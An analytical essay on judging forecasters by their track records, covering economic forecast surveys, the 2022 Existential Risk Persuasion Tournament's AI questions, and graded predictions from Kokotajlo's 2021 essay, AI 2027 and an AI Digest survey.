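The adjusted correlation of 0.52 is somewhat lower than the 0.65 between consecutive years in the Good Judgment Project, as one would expect when the forecasters are professionals, who differ less in skill than volunteers do, and the gap is much longer. Part of the persistence came from habits that forecasters could have corrected. When Clements used each person's own past errors to adjust their later forecasts, the correlation fell to 0.36. Participants whose forecasts were furthest from the average were usually the least accurate, as in the newspaper survey that Denrell and Fang studied.

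Adjusting for difficulty gives a crisis quarter no more weight than a quiet one, which is a drawback for anyone interested in crises. An excellent forecast in a crisis can bring someone's relative error at most 1 below the average, while a poor forecast in a calm quarter can push it much further above. A ranking on this scale therefore mostly measures reliability in normal times.

Rich and Tracy examined whether forecasters who do well in calm periods also do well in difficult ones. Using the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2018, they fitted a line for each forecaster relating the size of that person's errors to the panel's average error. A slope above 1 means that the person's errors grow faster than other people's as forecasting becomes harder. Few forecasters were better than average throughout. Most did relatively well in either calm or volatile periods, but not both.

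These are the predicted ranks of four of the 33 people who forecast output growth a year ahead:

| Forecaster's number | Rank when the average error is 0.25 points | Average error 1 point | Average error 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| 22 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 29 | 7 | 1 |
| 36 | 32 | 33 | 31 |

An average error of 2 points is rare, since fewer than one survey in ten had an average error above 1.45. Of the ten people who ranked highest in the calmest conditions, only four were also in the top ten at an average error of 2 points, and about three would be expected there by chance. A long and excellent record from calm years would have been almost no help in finding the best forecasters for a crisis.

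The true reshuffling is probably smaller. The ranks come from fitted lines, and the few surveys around the 2008 crisis strongly influence the slopes. When chance makes a fitted slope too steep, it also tends to make the starting point too low, which would sort people into two such camps even if they were all alike. But chance isn't the whole explanation, because in 11 of 12 comparisons Rich and Tracy rejected the hypothesis that all forecasters were alike. Their method could show which people did better in volatile times only after such times had occurred.

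The outcomes in that study end in 2019, so it cannot show whether the people who did well in 2008 also did well during the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) reviews inflation forecasts from 2020 to 2024 and finds large errors among households, professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's own policymakers. It also describes the rise in prices as the largest in 40 years. A forecaster who habitually predicts high inflation would have looked excellent in 2021.

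## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its AI questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked people with strong forecasting records on other subjects to predict AI progress and threats to humanity. They had little comparable history to guide their AI forecasts, whereas economists facing a recession can study earlier ones. Over the next three years, AI advanced much faster than most of the forecasters expected.

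### Who took part

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.) The superforecasters had earned their status mainly on questions about geopolitics and economics that resolved within two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

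*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed groups where the two could try to persuade each other. They could revise their forecasts along the way. The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, they rewarded long-range answers partly by reciprocal scoring, which pays people for correctly predicting other participants' answers. The paper treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, although it warns that they are not necessarily correct.

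In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The gap was widest for AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

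The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to risks from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The remaining experts may therefore have been unusually worried or unusually well informed about AI, and either would have made them more likely to expect rapid progress.

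### Faster AI progress than either group expected

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute graded the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The 172 presumably include each date and part of the tournament's 59 main questions as a separate question. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY a test of understanding long texts. The fourth measure was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

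| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even good forecasters sometimes give low probabilities to things that happen, so doing so once is not strong evidence of poor skill. But all four surprises went in the same direction, and each time superforecasters gave the actual outcome less than half the probability that experts did.

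If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would make them about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models led to all four. If the four together are only as informative as a typical one of them, the ratio is about 3. The right ratio is probably closer to 3 than to 65.

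Some of the experts' lead also came from following the news. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a separate AI forecasting project, examines the early forecasts. In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. In July 2022, about when those forecasts were due, a system called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the superforecasters missed this result and that the experts may simply have heard of it in time. Still, knowing about new results is an advantage in a fast-moving field, and the superforecasters remained behind after months of discussion with the experts.

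Both groups were also overconfident. In August 2023, Steinhardt checked their forecasts early against the crowd forecasts on Metaculus. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The superforecasters had put each chance at 5%. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the crowd's chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. The superforecasters' calibration on short-term geopolitical questions had not carried over to a subject in which a record could rise by 43 points in a month.

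Forecasts of spending had the same fault. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with figures from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. Epoch estimated that someone had already spent $60 million on a single run by 2023.

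These results show that people with excellent records can be badly wrong soon after conditions change, but not that they will stay wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts in a later survey of AI progress in 2025 were mostly close to the actual outcomes.

### Climate technology and overall accuracy

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute compares their median forecasts for 2024 with the results:

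| Quantity | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. An evaluator might therefore conclude that subject knowledge beats general forecasting skill, or the reverse, depending on whether they looked only at the AI questions or only at these climate questions. A general tendency to expect a lot from new technology would produce both results. On the AI questions it would have looked like insight, as a habit of predicting high inflation would have in 2021. The comparison can't show whether experts had this tendency, because the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people.

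Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, a result that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* calls "overall performance parity." The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

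Two groups can score equally over 38 questions and still differ greatly on four of them. If each of the four AI measures had been a yes-or-no question on whether AI would do as well as it did, the superforecasters' Brier score on them would have been about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58 (lower is better). The experts' lead of 0.24 on those four questions would disappear from the overall average if they trailed by only 0.03 on each of the other 34. The overall score is a fair summary of forecasting on this mixture of topics, but the four AI questions matter more to someone who needs advice about AI.

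### Simple baselines and the median forecast

Individual participants failed to beat two baselines, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Questions of this kind favor the "no change" baseline, because ruling out disasters gives the best score as long as none happens. So the baselines did well partly because those few years passed without a nuclear attack or a similar disaster. Their success still weakens the case for trusting individuals on slow-moving quantities, where simply extending a trend line did as well or better.

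The median of the participants' forecasts was about 1 standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. This gain is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so asking many people and taking the median would have helped more than choosing between a superforecaster and an expert. The median may also have beaten a forecast of "no change", though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat a forecast that extended the past trend.

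The gain is easiest to explain for the average, which behaves much like the median when forecasts are spread evenly. For any question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts. If three people forecast 10%, 30% and 50% and the event doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117. The average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and it is the same if the event does happen.

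Averaging forecasts helps most when forecasters disagree, but it can't correct an error they share. Most participants in both groups underestimated AI progress, so combining their forecasts would have left most of that error in place.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

One purpose of the tournament was to test whether short-run accuracy could help people decide whose forecasts for the rest of the century to believe. If the most accurate forecasters had given the highest or lowest estimates of risk, people might have had some reason to move toward those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

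Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk would help show which beliefs are true only if short-run skill carried over to forecasts about 2100, which nobody can check yet.

Perhaps short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk are unrelated. The correlation between them was near zero for several kinds of risk, but that is little more evidence than a single near-zero correlation would be, because the Forecasting Research Institute had found earlier that risk estimates were highly correlated across topics. People who worried about AI also tended to worry about pandemics and nuclear war.

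#### Noise in the accuracy scores

A noisy measure of accuracy makes any correlation with it look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation. Suppose a measured score is skill plus luck. Luck is unrelated to a person's beliefs about 2100, so it does not add to the covariance between score and belief. But it does widen the spread of the scores, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads. The result is

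observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. It is the same quantity as the weight that a record deserves in the shrinkage calculation. With a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.4 × √0.3, or about 0.22.

With 169 people, an observed correlation needs to be about 0.15 from zero to be significant at the 5% level. This gives the range of true correlations that would fit an observed correlation of exactly zero:

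| Reliability of the accuracy scores | What a true correlation of 0.4 looks like | True correlations that fit an observed zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

The formula that gave a 60-question record in the Good Judgment Project a weight of 0.65 gives 38 independent questions a weight of 0.54 and 14 a weight of 0.3. The tournament's effective number of independent questions is likely to be well below 38, because the AI questions depended on one trend and questions about rare events that didn't happen barely separate one sensible forecaster from another. A reliability of 0.3 is therefore a plausible guess.

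Beliefs about the distant future are noisy too. Hadshar reports that in a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. If beliefs have a reliability of 0.7 and scores have a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.4 between them would be measured as about 0.18.

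The tournament had a reasonable chance of detecting a strong link. If reliability was 0.3 and beliefs were measured perfectly, a true correlation of 0.4 would have been statistically significant about four times in five. The data are evidence against a link that strong, but they provide little evidence about a weak one, and even a weak link can easily affect how much weight a record deserves.

#### Questions on which the two sides agree

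A scored question separates two forecasters only to the extent that their probabilities differ, so adding questions on which they agree would not help. The tournament's full report found surprisingly high agreement between the participants most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result that could embarrass them is due soon.

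Karger and colleagues' explanation reflects poorly on the worried forecasters, but there is another possible one. Someone who expects AI to be harmless until it reaches a certain level of capability, and very dangerous after that, would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without contradicting themselves. Accuracy on the 38 questions cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

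The lack of suitable questions seems to me the best explanation of the near-zero correlation, and noise makes the problem worse. If noise alone were responsible, a correlation should emerge as more questions of the same kind resolve, but it won't if the two sides agree about those questions.

The AI questions are a partial exception, because the two groups did disagree on them. The experts expected faster progress and also gave higher estimates of risk, and temperament alone does not explain this link. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence or transformative AI arrives by 2070. That would bring their estimate to between 1% and 2%, still below the experts' 3%. Being wrong about the pace of AI is therefore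 a reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates, but it explains only part of the disagreement. The rest is about what advanced AI would do, and test scores from 2024 provide little evidence about that.

Another early indicator in the tournament was how well participants predicted each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk from every source. They may have understood the arguments better. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with views near the middle of the group would predict its answers well without knowing more about the world. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how much others shared their view.

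### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The institute plans to compare people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and eventually 2050, which will directly test whether short-run accuracy predicts accuracy over eight years. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that most old long-range forecasts can't be compared with any baseline method, but the institute can compare the tournament's forecasts with baselines that assume no change or extend the 2022 trends to 2030.

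Some of the questions will do little to show which group forecasts better. For example, both groups expect about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so neither can gain an advantage from the result.

Some of the tournament's AI questions will be informative only if they resolve in one direction. One asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A Yes would favor the experts by a factor of nine, but a No would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, which is almost no evidence. Hadshar notes that the 9% figure comes from only five people. The median of all 12 to 15 experts who answered was 3%.

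Another question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100. If a system met all four conditions in 2029, the date would fall outside the superforecasters' range but just inside the experts'.

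Forecasts of spending on AI may prove more useful, because they feed directly into estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts the tournament's answers into an Epoch model that estimates the date from trends in computing, spending and algorithms:

| Inputs | Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | Median arrival of transformative AI |
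|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own | 34% to 91% | 2036 |
| Experts' | 6% to 20% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters' | 6% to 11% | 2065 |

By 2030, several more years of spending data will show which of these growth rates was closest. The model may be wrong, and its dates also depend on inputs other than spending. But its long-run forecast relies partly on a short-run forecast of spending, so an error in the spending forecast is a reason to change the long-run one. Few of the 38 resolved questions were connected to a long-run forecast in this way. To find more that are, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds.

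## People who forecast rapid AI progress

Most participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to advance much more slowly than it did. A smaller number of people had made written predictions of rapid progress, and many readers now treat their early success as a reason to believe their next predictions. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within three years. The summary lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario.

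### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, wrote 2023 as if that account had come true, and continued this way through 2026. In the story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022. In 2023 the hype is enormous and revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before they answer, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating components. AI assistants start doing useful work in 2026.

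Much of what Kokotajlo's essay predicted happened in roughly the right years. Collier (2026) interviewed him about the essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found its predictions "frighteningly accurate". The essay's bureaucracies resemble today's systems of AI agents, and its models that write notes to themselves resemble today's reasoning models.

Kokotajlo's essay also contained clear errors. He predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. He expected an AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level in 2025, which happened in 2022, and he expected such games to become the way to train agents, which did not happen. New chip factories did not end the shortage in 2024, as he had predicted. His largest miss was the prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological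 territories by 2026. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, although he thinks nobody has measured the effect of AI propaganda well.

The most systematic outside grading comes from Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, who extracted 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
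| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Spicer's own summary gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, which is an addition error. The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% to 44% over three years. Spicer found the technical predictions more accurate than the social ones and thought the essay, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities.

The grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who published AI 2027 with Kokotajlo a few weeks later. Some predictions, such as "The hype is building", are hard to grade. Spicer lists the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive successes, while Collier counts it as a miss because some companies did train bigger models.

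The essay also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Even a very good forecaster would get parts of such a story wrong. If 35 claims each had an 80% chance of being true and were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 0.04%. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed story offers specific hypotheses to test. Kokotajlo had asked anyone criticizing the essay with hindsight to produce an equally detailed story that they had written in 2021. That is a fair request, because without comparable stories from other well-informed people, it is unclear whether 19 out of 35 is exceptional or merely good.

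Readers also tend to overlook that the essay left out Kokotajlo's longer-run views. His median date for advanced AI was then about 2029, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He later said that many people who expected to wait 20 years or more had found the published part plausible. If so, its success up to 2026 is only weak evidence for his long-run view over theirs, just as agreement on short-run questions limited the evidence from the 2022 tournament.

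### AI 2027, graded by its authors

AI 2027 made more precise claims, so its authors could check them against data. They wrote a detailed trajectory and later estimated how fast reality was moving along it. If the scenario predicted that a test score would rise 10 points in a given period and it rose 5, progress on that test was half as fast as predicted.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025,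 four months later than in the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, though the race between the leading companies was closer than predicted.

The AI 2027 forecasters then used the pace to adjust their dates. The scenario has AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that events will follow the scenario's path and differ only in speed.

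Anyone who grades their own forecasts has to make choices that affect the result. The AI Futures Project averaged its measures by category because seven of its 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, and it did not want those to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project used the less flattering average for its main figure, which is a sign of honesty. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as one of its forecasts and 0.66 times as fast as another, which it had originally published with an error in the graph.

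Second Thoughts, an outside blog, thought even 65% was too generous. It pointed out that by the authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as predicted, and that the overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Both points were correct, but the blog's is more important for the scenario's main claim that AI will speed up AI research.

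A volunteer with no ties to the authors has kept a separate tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario. In 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track and four as behind, with the other 22 still undecided. The success rate is 51% if the undecided predictions are included in the total and 87% if they are left out.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. It had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which had been among the clearest disappointments, so the February and August figures are not directly comparable. Dropping forecasts about dates long past makes sense for measuring the current pace, but not for judging a track record. The update also counted a miss on China, which had not merged its AI projects as the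 scenario predicted. The largest error was on how prominent AI would become in public opinion, though the update suggests that the survey question may have been a poor choice.

The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that its members may have subconsciously chosen inputs to their model that confirmed their existing views. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when AI will automate programming, based on task length, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, so the same bias could have affected each of them, and their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be.

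### A survey of 421 forecasters

The record of a few famous people could be a fluke, so a larger group is a useful check. The website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI reports that most had professional or academic experience in AI, and that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column gives the share of forecasters' 80% intervals that contained the outcome, which should be about 80% for well-calibrated forecasters.

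| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
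| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The AI Digest forecasters did well on the benchmarks. Their medians were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and their intervals contained the outcome about 81% of the time on average, although only about a third of participants gave any. They did much better than the tournament's superforecasters on AI, but they had an easier task, since they forecast one year ahead instead of two and had recent trends to extend. Their results still show that people who follow a field closely can be calibrated about it during a period of rapid change.

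They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' combined revenue had probably reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the better starting figure. It actually grew almost fivefold. Public concern was less than a third of the median forecast.

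People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the research benchmarks than those who expected it later. They scored −0.014 on average and the later group scored +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. The result is often useful against the idea that one camp has been vindicated, but most of the later group expected human-level AI in the 2030s, and hardly anyone in the survey thought it was many decades away.

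Benchmark results may also not settle the disagreement between the camps. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much a high score means, so both could forecast every benchmark correctly and still disagree.

### One cause behind many questions

Nearly all of these forecasts depend on how fast AI as a whole is advancing. When companies train better models, scores in programming, mathematics and computer use tend to rise together, and revenue usually follows. Epoch AI found that scores on the five research benchmarks were closely correlated and suggested they may reflect a single underlying capability.

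The formula for the effective number of questions, which earlier showed that 200 state results can be worth about eight, shows how little such a record contains. For 20 questions about AI from one period, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9.

If the correlation between questions is 0.5, even 100 questions are worth just under 2 independent ones. That correlation is only a guess, but at 0.3, 20 questions would still be worth only 3. By the earlier power formula, it takes dozens or hundreds of independent questions to separate two decent forecasters, so a few years of AI forecasts can identify someone who was badly wrong about the general pace but not much more.

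This makes the AI Futures Project's method more sensible than it may look. It estimates one overall pace, which treats the predictions as many measurements of the same thing instead of counting each hit as a separate success.

A shared cause also makes it hard to tell skill from habit. Suppose a set of questions asks whether AI will reach various milestones within the year. In a fast year 80% of them resolve Yes, and in a slow year 20% do. One forecaster always says 80%. Another can tell from the evidence which kind of year is coming and says 80% or 20% accordingly. A third always says 20%. Their expected Brier scores (lower is better) are:

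| Forecaster | Fast year | Slow year |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Says 80% or 20%, depending on the evidence | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always says 20% | 0.52 | 0.16 |

A forecaster who always predicts fast AI progress and one who can tell fast years from slow ones in advance will have identical records after any number of fast years. An economist who predicts a crash every year is visibly wrong in calm years, but AI has not had a slow year since these forecasters became famous. One slow year would distinguish the two forecasters. Until then, following either works equally well, so the difference matters most to someone who needs to know whether and when progress will slow.

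### Questions that separate habit from judgement

Even a fast period contains disappointments, and these are the most informative parts of a forecaster's record. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says there had been good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. If they were right, AI systems might by August have been completing half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Instead, the length of task that AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, which was about 50% faster than usual but not the large jump those arguments had suggested. Greenblatt had said in advance what very fast progress would look like and adjusted when it did not arrive, which a habitual optimist would have no reason to do.

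Forecasts of AI's effects on actual work are another good test of skill, because someone who only extends benchmark trends will tend to get them wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. AI 2027 projected that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the trial was one reason to doubt this. Later evidence, described below, pointed the other way. In hindsight, the trial measured weak early tools and was a poor guide to the next two years.

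In their failed predictions, the fast forecasters all expected society to react to AI sooner than it did. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to reshape politics, AI 2027 expected China to merge its AI projects and the public to pay much more attention to AI, and the survey's forecasters overestimated public concern. These forecasters all move in the same circles and read each other's work, so this could be one shared error rather than several independent ones, but it is still relevant to their scenarios of how governments will respond to advanced AI.

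The direction of the errors is also evidence, because a person who always expects fast progress should err mainly by expecting things too soon. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories and propaganda too soon, but he was too late on Diplomacy and the chip restrictions, and too cautious about chatbots. His essay predicted that hundreds of millions of people would use them regularly in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. It also predicted that hype would fade in 2024 as high expectations went unmet and growth in chatbot users slowed, which Spicer picked out as one of the worst misses. Errors in both directions don't prove good judgement, but they are more likely to come from someone trying to work out what would happen than from someone who is merely enthusiastic.

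### Who gets noticed

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opened by saying of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. Kokotajlo's predictions became famous after they came true, and people whose predictions failed rarely get such introductions. For example, *grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) graded a timeline its writer had published for the same years and reported many failures alongside some successes, but few people cite it. If enough people publish timelines, some will look skilled by luck.

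The more people who made forecasts, the more likely it is that one of them did well by luck. Kokotajlo wrote his essay for a workshop that encouraged others to do the same, but detailed year-by-year stories from 2021 are rare, so his is probably not the best of thousands. Many more people said that AI would advance quickly, and some of them were too optimistic. Kokotajlo mentions Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several other people at the leading companies who thought human-level AI would have arrived by now. He calls them a clear minority compared with those who dismissed the idea for years. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted the people in each group.

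Vague claims make forecasting skill harder to judge, because the people who make them can count almost any outcome as a success. Anthropic predicted that it would have "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but calls for more precision and for intermediate predictions that people could check along the way. Even specific claims lead to arguments. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, and finds three predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The clearly wrong prediction was that openly released models would fall far behind. In the discussion of *how did leo do*, an earlier evaluation of the same essay, readers disputed that verdict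 more than any other. The scorecard handles this well by stating beforehand what evidence would reverse each verdict.

### A sound model or a lucky bet

The case for giving Kokotajlo credit rests mainly on the order of events in his essay, which predicted chatbots first, then models that reason in text, then agents built on top of them. Belief in fast progress alone would not have led someone to predict that order. He told Collier that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. Others can examine this method, and it worked for several steps. He also says that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

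However, most of the essay's success depends on one proposition, that scaling up language models would keep producing useful new abilities. People who accepted it in 2021 were right about many things at once. Some had good reasons, while others were optimistic by temperament or belonged to a group that believed it. The outcome can't be used to tell them apart, because they would all have made the same prediction. It does make the proposition more credible, and the people who accepted it more credible compared with those who rejected it.

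Forecasters of rapid AI progress deserve substantial credit for their record. Collier, who describes herself as a moderate by instinct, accepts that extreme optimists about AI's abilities have been right more often than moderates, and finds this worrying. When asked how much his record should change her mind, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that AI 2027 covers fewer years than the 2021 essay but more changes in technology. These changes include AI teams much larger than today's, models that keep learning after training, and an "intelligence explosion" in which AI research accelerates itself.

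I would put more weight on that last difference than he does. The record from 2021 to 2026 comes from a period when people did nearly all AI research and companies kept increasing their computing power. Forecasts about automated research concern different conditions. Insight into the earlier period is some evidence of insight into automated research, because both require understanding how AI systems improve. But the earlier successes do not test the new assumptions, particularly about how much AI research can speed up without more computing power.

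### Changes of mind in late 2026

In November 2026, METR provided direct evidence about automated research by estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI, which puts the trend five months ahead of AI 2027. In February, the same group had graded this part of the scenario as its weakest. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

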